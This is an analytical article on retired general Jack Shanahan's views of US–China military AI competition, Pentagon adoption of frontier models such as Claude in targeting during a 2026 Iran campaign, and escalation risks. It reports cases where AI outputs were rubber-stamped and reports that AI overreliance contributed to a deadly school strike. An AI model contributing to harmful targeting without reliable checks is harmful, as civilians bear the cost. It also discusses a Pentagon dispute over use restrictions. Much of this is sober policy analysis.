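# Jack Shanahan on US–China competition and race dynamics in military AI

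## Who Shanahan is, and why he says the United States must adopt military AI faster

Jack Shanahan is a retired United States Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first two organisations for fielding artificial intelligence. Since leaving the service in 2020, he has testified, lectured and written about the rivalry between the United States and China in military AI. He argues that the American armed forces are adopting AI too slowly. He also argues that the two countries, each alarmed by the other's progress, could push each other into fielding unsafe systems and misread each other in a crisis. Others in the debate tend to treat these positions as alternatives.

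Shanahan trained as a navigator, flew in F-4 and F-15E fighters, and later commanded 30,000 people in Air Force intelligence and surveillance, according to the official biography accompanying *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), his written statement to a Senate armed services subcommittee. By 2015 he was in the Pentagon's intelligence office. Drones and other sensors were sending back more material than analysts could get through, even in twelve-hour shifts, he recalled in a 2021 interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. From April 2017 he directed Project Maven, which aimed to shift much of that work to computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The project had four start-ups under contract within four months and Google two months after that, and it delivered its first algorithm to combat operations within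 six months. Shanahan called that algorithm "crude and brittle" but said it improved with use. Google employees protested against the company's part in Maven, and the partnership ended after about a year and a half.

In December 2018 he became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), whose job was to spread AI across all the services. He retired after 36 years in uniform, and the Chief Digital and AI Office has since absorbed the JAIC, according to *Jack Shanahan* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a consultant on AI for national security, according to CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. He also takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. Through his work he has seen first-hand how hard it is to get AI out of a laboratory and into a large military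 bureaucracy. He has had to rely on other people's intelligence about what the Chinese armed forces do with AI, and he has complained about how little of it there was.

### A race or a competition

At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked Pentagon witnesses how the United States would stop China from carrying out its plan to become the leader in AI by 2030. Michael Brown, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, answered that the country already knew "how to win a tech race" because it had won one against the Soviet Union. He wanted federally funded research, more science and engineering education and a sense of national purpose, and he saw "no time to waste in this race with China" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-502*). Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who had backed Maven, said at a briefing in April 2021 that American technical predominance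 was "under severe threat" for the first time since the Second World War (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Pentagon's former software chief told the *Financial Times* in October 2021 that the United States had already lost the contest with China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) cites his claim as an example of American alarm.

Paul Scharre, a colleague of Shanahan's at CNAS who studies autonomous weapons, thinks it is inaccurate to call the rivalry an arms race and prefers "adoption competition". He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, a strangely small share for a country in an arms race. He also worries that competitive pressure could distort militaries' judgement and lead them to hand control to machines. Critics who share that worry consider race language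 harmful as well as inaccurate, because a government that believes it is in a race always has a reason to cut corners.

Shanahan agrees in part with each camp. He told an interviewer in December 2019 that the rivalry was a strategic competition and that "arms race" was the wrong name for it. His lecture that day suggests why. He said that AI resembles electricity or computers and "is not a weapons system, a gadget or a widget". A country gains from electricity only as far as its institutions learn to use it, so governments can't compete over it by counting what they own, as they can with missiles. He was still challenging the arms-race narrative in July 2025, according to CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview. Like Brown, he considers adoption urgent, but he also considers haste dangerous, because two rivals who rush out untested systems end up in what he calls a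 "race to the bottom".

Shanahan does not always choose his words this carefully. In 2019 he said the Chinese were "sprinting", and in 2021 he told ITIF that the United States had to work out how to protect its commercial AI industry "or we're going to lose". He and Brown disagree more about what winning would mean than about how much China matters. When it was Shanahan's turn to answer Shaheen in that 2019 hearing, he talked about schools, military courses and a shortage of talent that would take decades to fix.

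### The argument for urgency

Shanahan's case for faster adoption starts with China's intentions. He told the Senate in March 2019 that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience* (2019), by Jeanette Steele for the U.S. Naval War College, describes a lecture and interview he gave nine months later. He said that China saw AI as a way to leapfrog American advantages, and that its military had identified "intelligentization" as a revolution comparable to the one brought about by the internal combustion engine.

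The term comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation added engines, informatisation added networks, precision strike and computerised command, and intelligentization is meant to rebuild the forces around AI. Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed up this last phase. It appeals to a country that is behind because, if the kind of war changes, the leader's investment in the old kind loses some of its value. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Shanahan therefore had good grounds for his reading of Chinese ambition. It is much less clear what the ambition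 amounts to in practice, because the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war, and Bresnick considers the definitions deliberately vague.

Shanahan's next reason is speed. He expects future combat to pit "algorithms against algorithms", with events moving faster than people can decide. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* also attributes this assumption to him. A force that still relies on analysts watching screens would see and act later than one that had automated the work. He told an interviewer before a Naval War College audience that more than twenty years of fighting in the Middle East had left the American military unprepared for that pace.

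He used these two premises to build the example he has described as the starkest, in which China has a fully AI-enabled military in 15 years (the end of 2034) and the United States does not. He said that this "brings us an unacceptably high risk of failure".

A danger in the 2030s is a reason to act in 2019 only if adoption takes a very long time, and Shanahan knew the obstacles firsthand. He told the senators that the Pentagon had counted 511 projects in fiscal year 2018 with AI as their main focus, but that it was unclear whether they served a common end. The JAIC then had 30 people. He told ITIF that Maven's staff had driven pickup trucks from site to site to collect video tapes before they could train anything on them. The technology also came from companies the Pentagon did not control. During one negotiation, a start-up was considering Chinese money and would have taken it if the Pentagon's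 contract had come too late. Shanahan said in 2019 that commercial industry in China was "more than willing to help" the military, whereas he had lost Google's help on Maven.

Shanahan later found evidence in the war in Ukraine. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) told a Senate forum on AI that the side that adapts fastest, including by updating software and AI models already in the field, stands to gain an advantage. He also wrote that the choice was not between AI and older weapons such as the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used heavily: "it is AI and Javelins, and even AI in Javelins." Neither army in Ukraine was a fully AI-enabled force, so the war cannot show what such a force would do to one without AI, as in his 2019 scenario. The war is decent evidence for a narrower claim. It suggests that a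 good part of the advantage lies in the ability to keep changing software, which a military cannot buy all at once and store. Shanahan himself called the war an "early indicator" and warned that not every lesson would carry over.

His proposals in the same testimony follow from that diagnosis. He wanted substantially more money for AI, though he named no sum and said the services should first show that their requests matched the national strategy. He wanted the Pentagon to fix its underlying computer systems, especially data management, because nothing would scale without that. He said new weapon programmes should include AI requirements from the start, because he had learned from Maven the limits of adding AI to an old system as a "sidecar". The department should look first to commercial technology and adapt it. The services should also reorganise, using exercises and wargames to try out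 new structures, because he thought the forces that gain most from a new technology are those that reorganise to use it. He also asked for testing throughout a system's life and more willingness to accept risk.

### "Regardless" of China

In the December 2019 interview, Shanahan also said that the United States had to speed up its adoption of AI "[r]egardless of what China does or does not do". He immediately illustrated the point with a scenario in which China has succeeded completely. The two claims are in some tension and support different conclusions.

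The first is a claim about a general-purpose technology. If AI helps mechanics predict which helicopter part will fail, or helps analysts find a vehicle in ten hours of drone footage, the American military should want it whatever the PLA is doing. But this is a weak reason to hurry, because the military would still get these benefits if it adopted AI a year later. The case for hurrying rests on the comparison with China. How much risk to accept for the sake of speed, and how much money to move out of other programmes, depends on how fast the PLA is really going. The 15-year scenario doesn't help with these decisions, because it compares a force fully equipped with AI to one that has none, while Pentagon officials are choosing between somewhat faster and somewhat slower adoption.

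Shanahan told ITIF in 2021 that Chinese commercial AI was well documented, but that the military side was "a little bit of a black hole" because American intelligence agencies had not known what to collect or why. He knew that Beijing's cameras could catch jaywalkers, but he could not tell from that how the PLA used computer vision. He set up a group inside the JAIC to work on the problem. He suspected that the Chinese had the same trouble with the Americans, and he did not want to return to "the missile gap myth". That concern is the best reason to be wary of reading "regardless" as a call to prepare for the worst because Americans cannot see what the PLA is doing.

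The missile gap was a belief, widespread in Washington in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had shown that Soviet rockets could cross continents. American intelligence analysts could not count the missiles on the ground, so they relied on estimates of what Soviet factories might produce. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had photographs from the first spy satellites and put the number of Soviet launchers at no more than 25. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

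The parallel with AI is strong. Analysts could see an impressive civilian achievement and a declared ambition but not the military result, and they were tempted to infer it from the other two. Shanahan came close to doing so himself in 2019, when he said the Chinese were sprinting to put AI into "all aspects of their military"; he later said that nobody in Washington knew much about it at the time. Supporters of racing can argue that overestimating China is the safer error, because it wastes money whereas underestimating China could lose a war. But overestimating China could also persuade both sides to field systems before they work, a risk Shanahan accepts is real. His remedy in 2023 was better information, and his first recommendation was a continuously updated assessment comparing the United States with China and Russia, from funding and AI technology to how each military was organising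 to use it.

In that testimony he also rejected "any notion that the United States has 'lost'" to China. He wrote that the PLA faced challenges similar to the Pentagon's in scaling AI. Although he rated China less highly than he had in 2019, he still argued that the United States could not afford to slow down.

### What outsiders have found out about the PLA

For the CSET study *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 of the PLA's AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The purchases covered intelligence analysis, information warfare, predictive maintenance, logistics, navigation and target recognition. Much of this would look familiar to anyone who had worked at the JAIC. The contracts show what was ordered, but not whether the systems worked or whether any unit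 used them.

To find out what Chinese specialists thought was going wrong, Bresnick searched a large Chinese database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon" or "deterrence". He read the 130 relevant articles, 59 of which discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of those, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12; the other 11 had unclear or miscellaneous affiliations. Many of the authors thought the PLA was behind the American military. They worried about untrustworthy AI, insecure networks and communications that would fail in heavy combat, all of which also concern the Pentagon. They also described weaknesses that may be worse in China, including poor military data, inadequate sensors and testing, and a lack of common technical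 standards.

This supports Shanahan's statement that the PLA has trouble scaling AI. He would also recognise an irony from the missile gap, since Americans feared that China had overtaken them while Chinese experts feared the reverse. But this is still evidence of opinion, and Bresnick warns that the experts may not know of the PLA's latest work or have permission to discuss it, and that censorship may have removed the bluntest articles. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, which is reasonable but could overstate the PLA's problems. Chinese academics, like academics anywhere, have an incentive to describe problems that their own research would solve. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, just before large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed what both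 militaries wanted from AI.

The newest official American assessment is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report to Congress from the Department of War, which was called the Department of Defense until 2025. The report examines uncrewed systems that Chinese firms were advertising as intelligent, many of them at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. It describes their AI features as either "aspirational" or modest functions for narrow uses. Operators generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, fly the systems remotely or supply extensive other input. Sales brochures usually exaggerate, so their modest claims are some evidence that the technology was limited. But no military shows its most secret work at an airshow, and the findings describe 2024.

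The same report gives a reason for urgency that has little to do with AI. The department concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reads its message as "[s]imultaneous disruption and progress", with Chinese forces advancing toward that date despite sweeping purges of their leadership. RAND (2026), in a study of PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025, treats intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities and connects it to the longer-term goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Neither date matches Shanahan's 2034. His remark about Javelins fits a 2027 war better than his 15-year scenario does, because such a war would come too early for either side to have a wholly rebuilt force. The AI that mattered would be what each side had managed to add to the ships,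 aircraft and missiles it already owned.

China looks much stronger in commercial models than in military use of AI. American officials wrote in the 2025 report that Chinese firms and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American LLMs during 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). They listed uses in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. Limited access to advanced chips held the Chinese industry back that year, though firms were stockpiling them, getting more out of weaker ones and buying through shell companies. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which obliges civilian research to serve the armed forces, gives the PLA what the officials called "an opportunity" to adopt private-sector breakthroughs. But to turn a good model into a useful weapon or staff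 tool, the PLA also needs the military data, secure networks, testing and trained users that the writers Bresnick studied found lacking.

The United States has meanwhile done much to prevent its half of the 2019 scenario. American commanders used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, grew out of Shanahan's old project. By September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). These facts establish that the use was wide, but not that it was good. Still, the PLA has nothing comparable on the public record, and it last fought a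 major war in 1979.

If the two countries' models are close, an American lead in military AI has to come from using them better, as Shanahan has argued since he ran the JAIC. The evidence that China is about to leave the United States behind across the board is weaker, but it is more worrying in particular areas. After Chinese forces paraded drones in Beijing in September 2025 that could fly alongside fighter jets on their own, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was lagging China's, according to an April 2026 *New York Times* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*. A parade shows airframes but reveals little about the software inside them, and the 2025 report had found the AI in such aircraft mostly aspirational a year earlier. But a country already producing the aircraft would only need to update their software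 later.

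## Whether the military can move fast and still field reliable AI

Shanahan wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and also to test it harder than most other equipment. In his 2023 testimony, he wrote that there was "no inherent contradiction" between moving "at the speed of relevance" and keeping to the principles of AI assurance, by which he means test and evaluation combined with rules for responsible use. The testing includes red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

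Shanahan wrote that risk aversion "leads down a path toward irrelevance and even obsolescence". In the next paragraph, he called testing as important for AI as for any other military system, and even more important while the technology was young. One reason is that a model "drifts over time" because it is exposed to new data in service, as he said on a June 2026 panel transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Unlike an artillery shell, a model that passes its tests this year may behave quite differently next year.

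### A method for moving fast

Shanahan's method starts with narrow uses in which little can go wrong. In 2019 the JAIC was predicting breakdowns in helicopter engines and mapping natural disasters, and it planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. Shanahan's example of a good early project was a small quadcopter drone with enough AI to help soldiers clear a cave. The JAIC would "really prove that it works" before anyone built it in large numbers.

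The next step is to give users a minimum viable product early, which is the software industry's term for the simplest version that is of real use to someone. Developers, testers and users then stay in constant contact, so that a complaint from the field reaches a person who can fix the fault. Speed can help assurance this way, because fielding a rough version may reveal in the first month many of the worst mistakes that a programme would otherwise find only when it tests after eight years of development. The drawback is that the first users, some of whom are at war, are also testers.

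Shanahan therefore wants leaders to know "who can accept what risks (and at what level)". The armed forces already work this way with air strikes. He explained on the 2026 panel that a three-star commander usually approves a target, while the most sensitive ones can go up to a four-star, the defense secretary or the White House. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, similarly requires two senior reviews of any lethal autonomous weapon, one before design and another before fielding. The directive does not ban these weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

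Shanahan's best evidence that the method works is Maven, whose crude first algorithm was in combat use after six months. As the software improved, its users grew comfortable and "began to build some trust in the system", he told ITIF. Maven could start with a crude model because its task tolerated errors. If the software labelled a rock in drone video as a truck, the analyst lost a few seconds and the developers gained an example to train on. Errors were riskier than in engine maintenance because drone video can lead to a strike, but people still had to decide what the video meant.

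The six-month delivery is solid evidence of speed. The evidence for the improvement is mainly Shanahan's word, and he was in charge. The users' growing trust is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people under time pressure also come to trust unreliable machines, a tendency known as automation bias.

LLMs also fit the method less well than Maven's first algorithm did. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. Starting with a narrow use is hard when the model that drafts a routine order can also rank targets. A user can move from a low-risk task to a deadly one by typing a different question, without any developer or tester knowing.

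### The dispute over Claude

By early 2026 government agencies were using Claude widely, including in classified settings. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract since July 2025, and the administration had originally accepted the company's two restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. But in January 2026, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a Pentagon strategy memorandum directed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not give up its restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to do so.

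The day before the deadline, Shanahan wrote on social media that people could reasonably expect him to take the Pentagon's side, given his history with Google and Maven. "Yet I'm sympathetic to Anthropic's position," he wrote, more so than he had been to Google's in 2018 (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He said that "no LLM, anywhere, in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted the remark with Shanahan's permission (Marcus, *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*).

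Shanahan's doubts went well beyond weapons. In the same post, excerpted at more length in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*, he described frontier models (the most capable ones available) as "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and called over-reliance on them "a recipe for catastrophe". He wanted government, industry and universities to work out together how to ensure "secure, reliable, predictable use" of every company's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a similar technical reason for his restriction on weapons, writing that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Amodei's statement is more credible because suppliers seldom call their own products unreliable.

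The Pentagon's case was mostly about authority. An administration official, quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, wrote that technology deep inside the military must be under the "exclusive control" of elected and appointed leaders. A company can change its terms of use, and if it also interprets them, a commander can't be sure that the software will still work halfway through an operation. The official wrote that the department "can't trust a system a private company can switch off at any moment". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" so that no supplier could jeopardise critical operations.

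This is a good argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive. A military with several AI suppliers, each with its own list of refusals, would also have to plan around all of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who criticised how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, called the principle "entirely defensible". He thought the Pentagon should enforce it by declining to do business with firms that rejected the terms.

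But the argument is about who decides, whereas Shanahan questioned whether the technology works. A lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do reliably. The law does not fill this gap, because Directive 3000.09 is, as Rosen notes, internal policy rather than statute. The Pentagon could have treated Anthropic's warning as technical information without giving up its authority.

On 4 March the Pentagon punished Anthropic by formally designating it a supply-chain risk, under a statute officials had previously used against vendors linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards, though neither side has released the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved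 more deliberation than they got", according to Fortune (2026).

The dispute has since cooled, though the legal question has not been publicly resolved. The White House ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools, a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban in March, and the government said it would appeal. President Trump then said the company was "shaping up", according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*, from the spring of 2026. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so no single company can now leave it without a model. This gives the department much of the dependability it wanted but does little for Shanahan's concern, because, as Kane and Chaudhry report, it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models to match. General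 Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did call for "better contracts" that share risk between government and companies, a small part of the joint governance Shanahan asked for.

### Thirteen thousand strikes

The war against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that day that Claude was still "deeply integrated" into the Maven Smart System. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used the two together to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, that was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Commanders also used Maven to help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Shanahan said the system draws on 170 sources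 of information, and he thought it was fair to ask how much of its work was AI and how much was older techniques for matching and combining data.

The software clearly ran at scale in a real war, but its accuracy is not public. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who sat on the June panel with Shanahan, cited reports of an error rate of about 10 per cent for Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza and said he knew of no figure for Iran. An error rate of 1 per cent over 13,000 strikes would mean 130 mistaken strikes. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes people would have made unaided, and Shanahan insisted that any review afterwards compare the performance of humans, machines and the two combined.

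Shanahan had two main worries about the campaign. He said that in every American war, commanders get through their prepared target list in about two weeks and then demand more. AI makes those demands easy to meet, and the people who review the targets may end up "rubber-stamping" them. He disliked the boasting about a thousand targets a day, since ten might be enough if they were the right ten. He was also troubled that frontier models were "coming straight from a commercial company" into combat. He would have preferred a period of experiment first, with independent evaluation, and said he was "not convinced that is happening". So the Pentagon had adopted the early fielding that was part of his method, but left out much of the rest.

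The Pentagon's January strategy created a board with power to waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing, and required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Officials wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Shanahan liked about 80 per cent of the document but objected to "going fast at all costs". A line about using only models that provide "the objective truth" angered him because no frontier model does. In June a presidential memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers findings by the Government Accountability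 Office, Congress's auditor.

In 2019 Shanahan said that "real rigor in test and evaluation" set the United States apart from Russia and China. He would have trouble making that case now. Speed and assurance conflict when the deadline is 30 days and most of the oversight staff is gone, even if the two may be compatible in principle.

Kane and Chaudhry think this haste will be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. That would at least take bad systems out of use. But the Iran campaign offers little support for their prediction. Operators used Maven heavily, and too much trust looks like the more pressing danger.

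### What happened at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators put the reported toll at at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Klare reports that American officials told the *New York Times* an investigation had found the United States responsible.

The best-documented cause is old data. In 2019 an analyst noticed that a building listed as an Iranian naval facility had changed, and flagged this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes these details from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. CNN's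 sources, as relayed by Common Dreams, said that for reasons of "expediency" commanders had also bypassed warnings that the target list was badly out of date. All of these failures can happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

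AI's part in the strike is much less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site already on file. Amodei said he did not know how Claude had been used in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report, but its headline presents one contributing cause as the whole explanation. The public evidence does not establish that a model chose the school, or that a slower review by people would have saved it.

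Shanahan called the strike a "tragic mistake" in June and doubted that AI was the root cause. He admitted that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. As Maven's founder, he has a stake in the question, but he also criticized the military. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He speculated that AI might have prevented the strike by flagging that Google Maps showed a school at the site. Bloomberg's report is compatible with his view of the root cause, but if the report is right, his warning the same day about rubber-stamping was more important.

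Minab exposes a gap in his method. The fault was in the records, so a red team could have attacked the model for months without finding it. Constant contact between developers and users would not have helped either, unless it included the analyst who had written the note. Early fielding also works only if a failure leads quickly to a correction, and the lesson from Minab has spread slowly, even though new models were supposed to arrive every 30 days. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but senators were still demanding the full report in July. An official told CNN that the delay after April came from examining failures that went back years, according to KEYT.

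### Human approval and machine judgment

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*). Feldstein had made a similar point in June, when he estimated that a thousand strikes in a day left about seventy seconds for each decision (exact division gives 86). This is a crude measure, because teams work in parallel and can review fixed targets long before a war. But the Minab site was a fixed target that people had reviewed several times. More time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to consult a source other than the same old file.

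Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, favors giving machines a larger role in decisions. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he argued at a roundtable in July that they can outperform human operators in some instances. If he is right, requiring a person to make every decision will sometimes get people killed. His argument is most persuasive for tasks such as air combat, where engineers can simulate an engagement thousands of times and count who wins. It is weaker for judgments that can't be tested this way, such as whether a particular naval compound has become a school.

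Shanahan's view is closer to Kendall's than his remarks about Anthropic might suggest. He said on the panel that the military sometimes seemed to set a higher standard for machines than for people, that he was "equally concerned about human biases", and that only data could settle the comparison. He objects to letting machines decide before anyone has collected that data.

### Which of his judgments have aged

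In 2021 Shanahan told ITIF that he took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, "off the table" and left it to researchers looking 50 to 100 years ahead. Five years later, a single commercial model can write software, do advanced mathematics and help a headquarters rank targets. Whether that counts as general intelligence is debatable, but it is no longer sensible for planners to leave the matter to the 2070s. In the same interview, Shanahan said that self-driving cars able to handle unusual conditions were "a long, long way away". On the 2026 panel, Feldstein said that self-driving cars were probably already far safer on average than human drivers.

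Shanahan seems to have noticed the change. Commenting on a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, he wrote that he was sceptical of extinction but that his scepticism might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". Marcus reprints that comment too.

Shanahan's February 2026 verdict on LLMs has held up better. It applied to any LLM "in its current form", so a later model may deserve a different verdict, but greater capability alone would not justify one. A model can produce a brilliant proof after many failed attempts, and a mathematician can check it before anyone relies on it. A commander often can't check a proposed target this way, because the fact that would rule it out may be in another database. Unlike exam writers, an enemy also tries to deceive sensors. And results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

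Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 test in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The figures are too old to describe the models now in use, but they illustrate how uneven reliability can be. The only way to know how a current model performs on a military task is to test it on that task.

### Where the method runs out

Shanahan's method works well when a failure is easy to see and can be undone. A mechanic who opens a healthy engine on a model's advice can see that the model was wrong and close the engine again. The method is harder to apply to uncrewed submarines, which can't easily report errors or receive fixes while submerged. Shanahan described getting updates to them as one of the most difficult challenges ahead. He expects some of them to collide with things, despite the size of the ocean. The Navy can absorb the loss of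 a vehicle while it learns, as long as the vehicle doesn't hit something with people aboard.

Learning by early fielding is weakest where the first failure is irreversible. A basic early version of a weapon that chooses its own targets can still kill the wrong people. For such weapons, Shanahan has to rely on simulation, exercises and senior reviews before fielding, which mainly catch faults that somebody has thought to look for. The fault at Minab was of that kind. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so checking the target files against public records before the war would have been simple, though it would have needed staff with the time to look and the authority to delay a strike. Shanahan has never proposed learning by early fielding for nuclear command and control, which he called the "one area where I pause" in 2019.

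## How accidents and misread signals could lead to escalation

If a weapon that entered service too early kills a member of a rival's armed forces, the rival's leaders may have only hours to decide whether somebody ordered the killing, and they may know little about how the weapon works. Shanahan fears that competition between the United States and China makes such an accident more likely and harder to explain. In 2025 he extended the argument to nuclear crises, in which AI could mislead leaders even if it had no role in launch orders.

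### The race to the bottom

In his 2023 testimony, Shanahan described a cycle that begins because neither government knows much about what the other's military AI can do. Leaders in both countries hear exaggerated claims and become "convinced that the other side is rapidly developing AI-enabled military systems". Each side assumes that it is behind, or soon will be, and deploys its own systems before it has tested them properly. The other side sees these deployments as confirmation of its fears and hurries too. This can happen even if neither government is hostile or reckless, because both might prefer to test for longer but conclude that waiting is more dangerous.

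Alarm in Washington and the worries of the Chinese specialists Bresnick read support the early links. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models gives some support to the last link on the American side. It is harder to show that the PLA is cutting its own tests in response, because so little about its testing is public.

The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1980 that rapid and unpredictable technological competition can be compatible with stability if military power stays tolerably balanced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) replies that the naval competitions of the late nineteenth century were well understood, whereas nobody yet knows how well military AI performs, and leaders in both countries exaggerate what it can do. He limits this reply to the immediate future, which seems right, because Gray's argument would become stronger if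 both sides learned what their systems could and could not do.

Shanahan's own testimony could also contribute to the cycle. A Chinese official seeking more money and fewer tests could quote its line that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". Shanahan answers that a country can hurry and still test. But a rival can see the hurry much more easily than the testing.

### An accident nobody believes

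Experts from the two countries simulated such an accident in unofficial meetings known as Track 2 talks. An anonymous former senior American official described the exercise in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The players represented invented countries with names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot, and the country responsible tried to prove that the strike was unintended and that the algorithm had gone wrong.

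The official said that with tensions so high between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". The victim would assume intent unless the other country had already done a lot of work on safety standards and on being open about its technology. The official thought this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to talk about broad principles. The account is one participant's recollection of a role-play, but simple arithmetic supports its conclusion.

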